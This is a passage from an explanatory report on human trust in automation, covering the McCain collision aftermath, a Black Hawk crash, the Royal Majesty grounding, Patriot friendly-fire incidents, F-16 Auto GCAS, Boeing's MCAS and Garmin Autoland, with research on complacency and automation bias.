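The NTSB said the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to the poor training and procedures. The Navy held Sanchez, his officers and his senior sailors directly responsible. It charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

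### What the Navy changed

The NTSB's summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), lists seven recommendations. One is that destroyers with IBNS should use computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. Others call for written procedures for moving steering and thrust between stations, instructions for ganging the throttles, and training standards that require sailors to show they can do a transfer. The recommendation about modes depends on the others because several captains had found the computer-assisted functions too complex for crowded waters. Ordering them to use those functions without better training would have replaced one risk with another.

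The Navy had already sent its own instructions to every destroyer, requiring captains to split steering and speed control between two sailors whenever they used IBNS. Sanchez had ordered the same split that night, but the NTSB criticised the decision to rearrange critical controls so close to other ships. In autumn 2018 the Navy also required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control.

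The Navy also surveyed the fleet, and the most common request was for physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, as saying that the touch screens had made the controls "just overly complex". Naval Technology quotes a more exact argument from the NTSB, that with mechanical throttles an operator can check by sight or touch whether the two are ganged and moving together. That might well have stopped the lee helmsman from slowing only one shaft, but it would not have stopped the steering from moving to his station.

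The Navy planned to fit the first throttles in the summer of 2020 and, according to Miller and colleagues, to retrofit 32 existing destroyers over seven years. The work was still far from finished in May 2023, when sailors from the destroyer Fitzgerald practised on the new controls at a Navy engineering centre in Philadelphia because their ship wasn't due to get them until 2024 (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*).

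By 2025 the Navy had also started to replace the software. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that the Delbert D. Black was the first destroyer to get a control system that the Navy owns and originally developed for aircraft carriers. Before the installation, her crew trained on a full mock-up of the bridge where instructors can simulate faults, while the McCain's crew had nothing comparable. The Philadelphia centre still supports IBNS alongside the new system, and its announcements do not include the number of ships that have received either the throttles or the software.

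### The Black Hawk off Florida

On the night of 10 March 2015 a US Army UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter crashed into Santa Rosa Sound, on the Florida coast, less than five minutes after take-off. It was carrying four Louisiana Army National Guardsmen and seven Marines on a training exercise, and all eleven died.

In their slides for *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths*, Brill, Rupert and Swanberg (2017) present the crash as one of two case studies for the claim that "in many cases, human distrust of automation is the killer". The three researchers, from US Air Force and Army laboratories, say that the crew became disoriented shortly after take-off and set up the "autohover", an automatic hovering function, but engaged it far too late. They then ask, "Why the reluctance to use automation?", but they don't answer the question or offer any evidence that the crew was reluctant. They also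 date the crash to June.

The official investigation has a different emphasis. Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy* (2015), which draws on the investigation file, reports that the mission briefings had set a minimum cloud ceiling of 1,000 feet and minimum visibility of three miles. The pilot flew even though, according to one witness, he had heard less than an hour before take-off that the ceiling was below 200 feet. About 15 seconds after reaching the water, he said he was "pulling back to the east", but the helicopter was turning north. It then climbed and dropped rapidly, flew backwards and spun.

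The pilot handed the controls to his co-pilot, who was also showing signs of disorientation. The co-pilot suggested using the autopilot. By then, about 17 seconds before impact, the helicopter was "outside the required flight parameters", so the autopilot didn't work. The investigators found no fault in it.

This supports Brill and colleagues on the timing, since the crew turned to the automation too late. Engaging it earlier, while the helicopter was still flying steadily, would plausibly have saved them. But the file as reported doesn't show that the crew distrusted the automation, and the co-pilot's proposal to use it is weak evidence against distrust. Disorientation could explain the delay just as well, because pilots who can't see outside may believe they are flying normally and have no reason to ask for help. Unfamiliarity could also have contributed. The pilot had about 82 hours in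 this model with night-vision goggles, and the co-pilot, although a Black Hawk instructor, had 13.

The investigators described a problem with the crews' trust in the pilot. They found that neither this crew nor the crew of a second Black Hawk on the exercise had challenged his decision to fly below the weather minimums. They thought this was probably because both crews respected him highly and were overconfident in his judgement and flying. They recommended refresher training on weather rules, disorientation and crew coordination. None of the recommendations that Marine Corps Times describes concerns the autopilot.

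### Harmful and prudent refusals

Other destroyer crews also set part of IBNS aside, with better reason. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians sometimes disabled the touch screen because accidental taps could move the rudder, and sailors then steered with the wheel. The technicians were switching off a part with a known fault, and sailors had a simple alternative. Sanchez's crew was also comfortable with its alternative, but switching modes removed a protection that nobody had complained about.

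Even so, using backup mode did not have to be reckless. A captain who knew that a single sailor could now take the steering could have forbidden transfers of steering near other ships, or had someone check which station was in control after each one. The McCain's crew did not replace the missing safeguard, and then made a transfer in heavy traffic. Setting automation aside is prudent only if the crew knows what the automation was doing and has another way to do it.

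Refusing to fly could have saved the Black Hawk's crew. The second helicopter turned back less than three minutes before the first one hit the water, and its crew survived, although the investigators faulted them for setting out at all. Once the first crew was in the fog, they needed to engage the autopilot before they lost control, while the flight still felt normal. It is easy to put that decision off then, even for a crew that trusts the autopilot completely.

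## The Royal Majesty and the Patriot batteries: crews that trusted too much

Unlike the captain of the John S. McCain, the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had few doubts about their equipment. Their satellite navigation had worked well for three and a half years. On the evening of 10 June 1995, in clear weather and a calm sea, the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. The officers thought they were 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

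### How the ship lost its position

The ship had left Bermuda at noon the day before. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge. The cable came loose from its connection about an hour into the voyage, and the GPS receiver had no satellite signal from about 1:12 p.m.

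The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from her last known position, speed and heading. It did not allow for wind and current, which were pushing the ship to the west-southwest. An error of 17 miles over 33 hours averages about half a knot, while the ship was making 14 knots or more.

The receiver did signal the change with a one-second chirp and the letters "DR" and "SOL" on its small screen. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

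The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions. The receiver marked its dead-reckoning data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a GPS receiver with no satellite signal to send blank data or repeat the same position. So the autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions, and the console display looked the same as before.

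As a further safeguard, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning, compared the result with the receiver's position, and sounded an alarm if the two were more than 200 metres apart. This check worked while the receiver was using satellites. Once both were dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, their positions agreed however far the ship drifted.

### The checks that would have exposed the error

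The captain required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They did, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the electronic map and both were wrong.

The ship also carried Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land. Near Bermuda the officers expected Loran and GPS to differ by up to a mile, and at half a knot the drift would have exceeded that in about two hours. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. on the second day, and that Loran showed the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. His account is hard to believe, because if the drift was steady, the gap was about 14 miles by then, and Loran should have shown the ship to the west. The NTSB found no sign that the Loran receiver was faulty and concluded that nobody was deliberately comparing the two systems.

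As the ship neared land, there was more and more evidence that she was in the wrong place.

| Time on 10 June | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 to 7:20 p.m. | A radar target where the first buoy of the shipping lane should be | The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare kept him from seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. |
| From about 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket. |
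| By 9:45 p.m. | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the captain he had seen it. |
| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. |
| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veers suddenly | He switched to manual steering. |
| 10:25 p.m. | The ship runs aground | |

The second officer later explained that he had reported seeing the buoy, which he had not seen, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had set his radar to a range of 6 miles, and at 12 miles it would have shown Nantucket. The depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 metres below the keel.

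### Why the officers stopped checking

The NTSB suggests that after GPS had worked well for three and a half years, the officers may have thought it unnecessary to follow the traditional practice at sea of using two independent sources of position. Their testimony suggested that they considered GPS better than any other positioning equipment on board.

Their experience had also misled them about what a GPS failure looked like. Now and then something blocked or disturbed the satellite signal for a few minutes, which made the electronic map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The officers therefore had good reason to expect to notice a GPS failure, but on this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. The letters "DR" and "SOL" had also appeared during those episodes, so the officers may have learned to ignore them.

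The second officer had joined the ship only on 1 May and had been standing watch alone for less than three weeks, so the equipment's long record of good performance can't fully explain his behaviour. He had learned the job from the navigator and the chief officer, who also plotted from GPS. He regarded Loran as a backup in case GPS failed, but without looking at Loran he had little chance of finding out that GPS had failed. The company's written rules required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but didn't say how.

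### Complacency and automation bias

The officers showed what researchers call complacency, or reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, when they read coordinates off the GPS receiver for 33 hours without noticing the "DR" beside them. The second officer also showed automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, when he went by the map despite reports of strange lights and no sighting of the buoy.

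Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence of complacency. Volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system detected and corrected engine faults. They were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated every ten minutes between about 88 and 56 percent for others. The volunteers with constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the missed faults, and those with varying reliability caught 82 percent. Volunteers who only had to monitor the automation caught almost all such faults (see section 1), whether or not its reliability varied.

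This last result makes the experiment an imperfect model of the Royal Majesty. Her second officer had two lookouts and little to do besides monitoring, so he should have done well if the laboratory result applied to him. But the volunteers dealt with faults every few minutes, while a ship's officer may go months without a serious one. Attention might well lapse over months even without a competing task.

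*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a standard experiment on automation bias. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that told them when and how to respond. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very good but not perfect. The aid failed to announce a few events. Students with the aid responded to these 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

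People make an omission error when they fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them, and a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt. The students made both kinds even though they had the correct information in front of them. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that experts, novices and teams are all prone to automation bias, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. It also finds that simple practice doesn't cure complacency.

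### The Patriot engagements

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks and shows them to the operators as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three people aboard the aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human factors involved. His main accounts are *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) and *Patriot Wars* (2017). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around their users.

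The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

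The second was a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley recounts how radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, but its seeker picked up the F/A-18.

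When the tactical director gave that order, he either didn't know or didn't remember that making a launcher ready would fire it. He hadn't decided to accept Patriot's classification, so it would be misleading to say that he trusted the system too much. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley attributed that recommendation to hindsight bias.

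### What the Tornado's attackers could see

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their one way to check was to send a coded radio query, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They sent the query and got no answer.

The lack of an answer was weak evidence that the object was hostile. The Ministry of Defence concluded that the Tornado's IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but this battery had never loaded it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that encrypted IFF performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. Patriot also used the failure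 to answer as one of the features that identified hostile missiles, so a crew that treated the symbol and the lack of an answer as separate evidence was counting the lack of an answer twice.

Other units might have known that the object was a returning Tornado. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

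The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments, but even a minute isn't long to identify an aircraft through a radio relay. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have looked very dangerous. They followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

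### How the Army taught crews to trust Patriot

The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley traces this attitude to the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Later tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures didn't reflect this. Their training consisted largely of what Army investigators called "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

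The crews trusted Patriot more than its reliability warranted, but they could hardly have judged that reliability themselves. They rarely saw Patriot engage anything, and the people who knew about its errors had not told them.

The Defense Science Board says that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq there were 9 ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but a crew looking at a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong. Two of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, that share would have been about 0.2 percent.

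(The 18 percent covers only the targets that Patriot units fired on. It leaves out any friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified but nobody engaged, so hostile symbols may have been wrong more often than that.)

Trusting the symbol would have been far more reasonable in the imagined war than in the real one, even with identical software.

### Keeping a human in charge

On the Royal Majesty and in the Patriot units, people formally had the final say, a safeguard often proposed after such accidents. The captain could have changed course at any time during the 33 hours. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew launched the missile at the Tornado, so the decision was formally theirs. In the F/A-18 case, the launchers couldn't fire until a person made them ready.

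The Royal Majesty's captain was a conscientious supervisor. He telephoned or visited the bridge repeatedly that evening, looked at the chart and the electronic map, and asked about both buoys. These four checks agreed because they all relied on the same faulty GPS data. The chart and the map both depended on the GPS receiver, the chief officer had identified the first buoy partly from its expected position on the map, and the second officer had vouched for the second buoy because the GPS showed the ship on track. The captain had plenty of time to check Loran himself, but nothing he saw or heard gave him a reason to.

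The Patriot crew had no independent information and no time to get any. Whether they had to approve the shot or could only veto it would have made little difference, because in both cases their main evidence for judging Patriot's classification would have been the classification itself.

The standby order before the F/A-18 shooting was a sensible attempt to give people a chance to check again. It failed partly because the control did not work as the tactical director expected. He could delay the shot, but once he gave the order to get ready, no one had to approve it.

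US policy had long required "positive human control" over systems like Patriot. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls would satisfy it. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He also doubts that even good training would make people reliable supervisors, because the job requires them to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

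Giving people more control can also create problems. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect kept Patriot from being used for the rest of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. He still thinks automatic operation is necessary against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended better links to other air defence units.

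The Army has since added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. In a test of revised software a few years after the war, Hawley found that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. A decade later, he reported that they still occurred in tests, particularly when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

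## Pilots and systems that take the controls

Hawley doubted that people could reliably supervise a system like Patriot. In a fighter, a hard turn can drain blood from the pilot's brain and leave the pilot unconscious, unable to supervise any system. Pilots who stay conscious can still lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target and forget the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force figures in which crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground make up 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of deaths among F-16 pilots.

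Since late 2014, F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls, steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The system can act without the pilot's consent, although the pilot can override it or switch it off beforehand.

### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

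Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, and Lockheed Martin describe roughly this sequence:

1. The system uses the aircraft's GPS position and altitude to predict its path.
2. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
3. If the path leads into the ground, it works out from the aircraft's performance how late a recovery could start and still succeed.
4. If the pilot hasn't acted by the time only a small margin is left, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 *g*.
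5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The 1.5-second margin came from flight tests, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings helped the engineers tell whether a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

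Earlier designers had defined a needless intervention by height above the ground. Defining it by time works much better, as a rough calculation shows. An F-16 diving at about 490 knots, or 820 feet per second, and pulling 5 *g* curves upwards at about 4 *g*, because gravity cancels about 1 *g*. The radius of that curve is 820² / (4 × 32.2), or about 5,220 feet. The aircraft therefore loses 5,220 × (1 − cos *θ*) feet of height as it levels off from a dive at angle *θ*, in addition to the height it loses during the 1.5 seconds.

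| Dive angle | Height lost in 1.5 seconds | Height lost in the pull-up | Height at which the recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 105 ft | 20 ft | 125 ft |
| 30° | 615 ft | 700 ft | 1,315 ft |
| 60° | 1,065 ft | 2,610 ft | 3,675 ft |

(This ignores the time the aircraft needs to roll upright and build up to 5 *g*, so the real heights would be somewhat greater.)

A system with a fixed floor of 1,315 feet would constantly interrupt pilots during low flying and act far too late in the steepest dive.

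Pilots can see a recovery coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the left and right of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move towards each other as the danger grows, and the pull-up starts when they meet.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give several reasons why that wasn't enough. Warnings are prone to false alarms, which reduce trust. They can't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

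### Why preventing crashes comes last

The designers ranked three requirements for Auto GCAS. The first is to do no harm, so it must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger. The second is not to impede the pilot, who must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

This order of priorities makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. If Auto GCAS kept interrupting attacks, they would do so, and it would prevent no crashes. The designers accepted that it would miss a few crashes, and aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds that had happened before.

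Waiting until the last moment also makes it more likely that an intervention is necessary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 100,000 dives towards the ground, one pilot is unconscious and the rest will pull up without help. A system that acted 5 seconds before the last possible moment might take control from 1,000 pilots who were about to pull up anyway, so only 1 of its 1,001 interventions would be necessary. If only one alert pilot had still not pulled up with 1.5 seconds left, a system that waited until then would intervene twice, and one of those interventions would be necessary. Both systems would save the unconscious pilot, but the second would give almost no pilot a reason to resent it.

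Waiting to take the controls leaves the system less room for errors in the map or the navigation data. It also leaves conscious pilots no time to judge whether the system is right, so they have to decide before take-off whether to trust it.

### What won over the test pilots

Koltai and colleagues questioned 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS, and Lyons and colleagues report on the same group. The pilots worried most that the system would take control when they didn't need it. They accepted it much more readily once the flight tests showed that it acted no earlier than they would have. They also liked its manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up at 5 *g*, because pilots are taught to do the same.

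Some of the resistance had little to do with the system's performance. Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash, and Koltai and colleagues heard the view that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Several test pilots said Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but they wouldn't need it themselves. There were also false rumours, including one that the system had failed to prevent a crash, when the aircraft hadn't been fitted with it.

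The pilots had plenty of evidence against such rumours. Shapiro reports that the tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The pilots also knew the engineers and thought they were competent, and some said this had raised their trust before they flew with the system. They were more willing to believe another pilot than a manager or an engineer.

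Eleven of them marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system at first and how much they trusted it now, compared with what they thought it could do. Most put their early trust well below the line for perfect calibration and their current trust slightly below it. They marked their early trust from memory, and the line depended on their own estimate of the system's ability, so the graph is better evidence of growing trust than of accurate trust. The test pilots had also helped to develop the system, which Koltai and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more positive than other pilots would be.

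A few answers pointed to misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he already felt more comfortable flying lower. The pilots disagreed about the chevrons because these let a pilot anticipate the recovery, or make his own first, but also show him how much closer to the ground he can go. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

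### Three years with F-16 squadrons

AFRL then studied ordinary F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results for each year.

| Year | Surveys | Interviews | "Activation rate" | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

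Lyons doesn't define the activation rate, but it is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, since he links its rise to pilots' growing direct experience.

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and had heard both good and bad stories. Early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with the system off, and others turned it off for formation flights, where a sudden climb could endanger nearby aircraft. Pilots' trust rose considerably after an early case in which the system prevented a crash.

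Lyons calls a save in the second year the tipping point. Shapiro seems to describe the same one. A student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 *g*, and his F-16 fell from over 3 miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. At first the instructor didn't know whether the student or the system had done it. They found out from the head-up display video, which then spread among pilots. By the third year it had become "kind of legendary", in Lyons's words, and pilots had also seen a video of a save with both a student and an instructor.

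If the activation rate means what it seems to, about two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never had Auto GCAS take control, yet all of the pilots trusted it. Their own experience of being rescued therefore can't explain most of that trust. Much of it must have come from stories, videos and training. This is unsurprising, because the system acts so rarely that a pilot could fly with it for years without it ever taking control.

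The F-16 also has a pilot-activated recovery system (PARS), which flies a recovery when the pilot asks for one, and this gave pilots one way to get some experience of their own. From the second year, instructors had pilots use it in training so they could learn what the manoeuvre felt like before they needed it.

Trust kept rising even though pilots began to complain in the second year about a new kind of nuisance activation. Lyons says that pilots could understand and predict the activations and had some control over them, and that a fix was on the way by the third year. This fits the older finding that people keep relying on a system with a fault they know about.

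It is harder to say whether the pilots' trust was well calibrated. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, concluded from the first year that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Lyons's "moderate at best" doesn't necessarily contradict this, since moderate trust may have been right for a new system with early errors. But "very high and universal" trust in the third year could be too high, and pilots who watch a video of a successful save don't learn about the cases the system can't handle. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots flew. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets). That could make strafing safer or encourage pilots to pull out later.

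The study can't show what caused the rise in trust. The researchers surveyed pilots repeatedly without a control group, while the software, the training and the stories were all changing. The number of survey responses also fell by 46 percent. In the extreme case, if the 65 least trusting pilots had stopped responding, average trust would have risen without anyone changing their mind. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because pilots also described in interviews their growing knowledge and particular events that impressed them. The researchers were also not fully independent, since their laboratory had helped to develop Auto GCAS and they passed their findings to its engineers.

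### How many pilots it has saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither source gives an end date for its count, so AFRL's may be older. Both counts exceed the Air Force's original forecast of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service life, but neither has yet reached its forecast of more than 14 aircraft.

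Calling an intervention a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That assumption is fairly safe when the pilot was unconscious four seconds from the ground, but less so when he was awake and might have pulled up late. Even so, the benefit is large for a system that intervenes so seldom. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, so at least 98 percent of them have never needed a save.

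The F-35 got Auto GCAS in 2019. The defence publisher Mönch reports that the original plan was for 2026. Lockheed Martin cites an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet, but all the saves the company lists are of F-16s.

Other forces are now adopting it. The US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week. Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

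### MCAS, a system the pilots didn't know about

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system that moved the controls without a command from the pilots, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. During manual flight with the flaps up, if a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

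The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS pushed the nose down when it didn't need to. Pilots could bring it back up with a switch on the control column, but five seconds later MCAS could push again.

On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS, an automated system that pushes the aircraft's nose down. The crew countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set it off on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS by then, and the Ethiopian crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move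 the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Lion Air accident is much closer to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse, because it began with the designers' choices. It fits neither misuse nor disuse, because the crew had never heard of MCAS and so neither trusted nor distrusted it.

A false activation was more dangerous with MCAS than with Auto GCAS. If Auto GCAS acts on bad data, it pulls the aircraft up, which is usually harmless outside a formation. When MCAS activated falsely, it repeatedly pushed the nose towards the ground, sometimes just after take-off. Auto GCAS's first requirement was to do no harm, which would have ruled out a system that could do this because of one bad sensor.

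After the crashes, pilots directed much of their anger at Boeing. In November 2018, American Airlines pilots told Boeing representatives that they deserved to know what was on their aircraft. The Southwest Airlines pilots' union sued Boeing the following year, alleging that the company had deliberately misled them about the MAX. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots had lost trust in the system's purpose, which amounts to trust in its designers. The Auto GCAS test pilots had gained this kind of trust by knowing the engineers. But a union seeking compensation for lost pay has reasons to stress how badly its members were misled. These protests also don't show how much ordinary pilots' trust in automation fell.

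The US regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and doesn't act if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle gets too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator for its failure.

### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help. It chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control and stops on the runway. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot seems incapacitated. A pilot can switch it off at any time.

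Garmin confirmed that its Autoland system first handled a real emergency from start to finish on 20 December 2025, on a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers. King Air magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, which quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, reports that the aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself. It flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely.

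On the way, Autoland's automatic radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", and early news reports repeated this. The operator says both pilots were fine and deliberately left the system on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they didn't know why the pressure had failed. They also couldn't hand Autoland part of the flight and do the rest themselves. According to the operator, they monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

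This account comes from the company that employed the pilots, who had not spoken publicly when the magazine discussed the case. The Federal Aviation Administration has confirmed only the outline. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the agency was investigating and said the system had activated after the aircraft lost contact with controllers. The landing is well established, but the pilots' reasons are less certain.

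Even if the operator is right, leaving Autoland on is not clear evidence of trust. As with the collision-avoidance orders that Airbus's autopilot flies, the system was already flying, and it was easiest to do nothing. Pilots with some doubts about Autoland could also have left it on as a sensible precaution, because people short of oxygen often don't notice that their judgement is failing. If a mask had leaked, the aircraft would still have landed.

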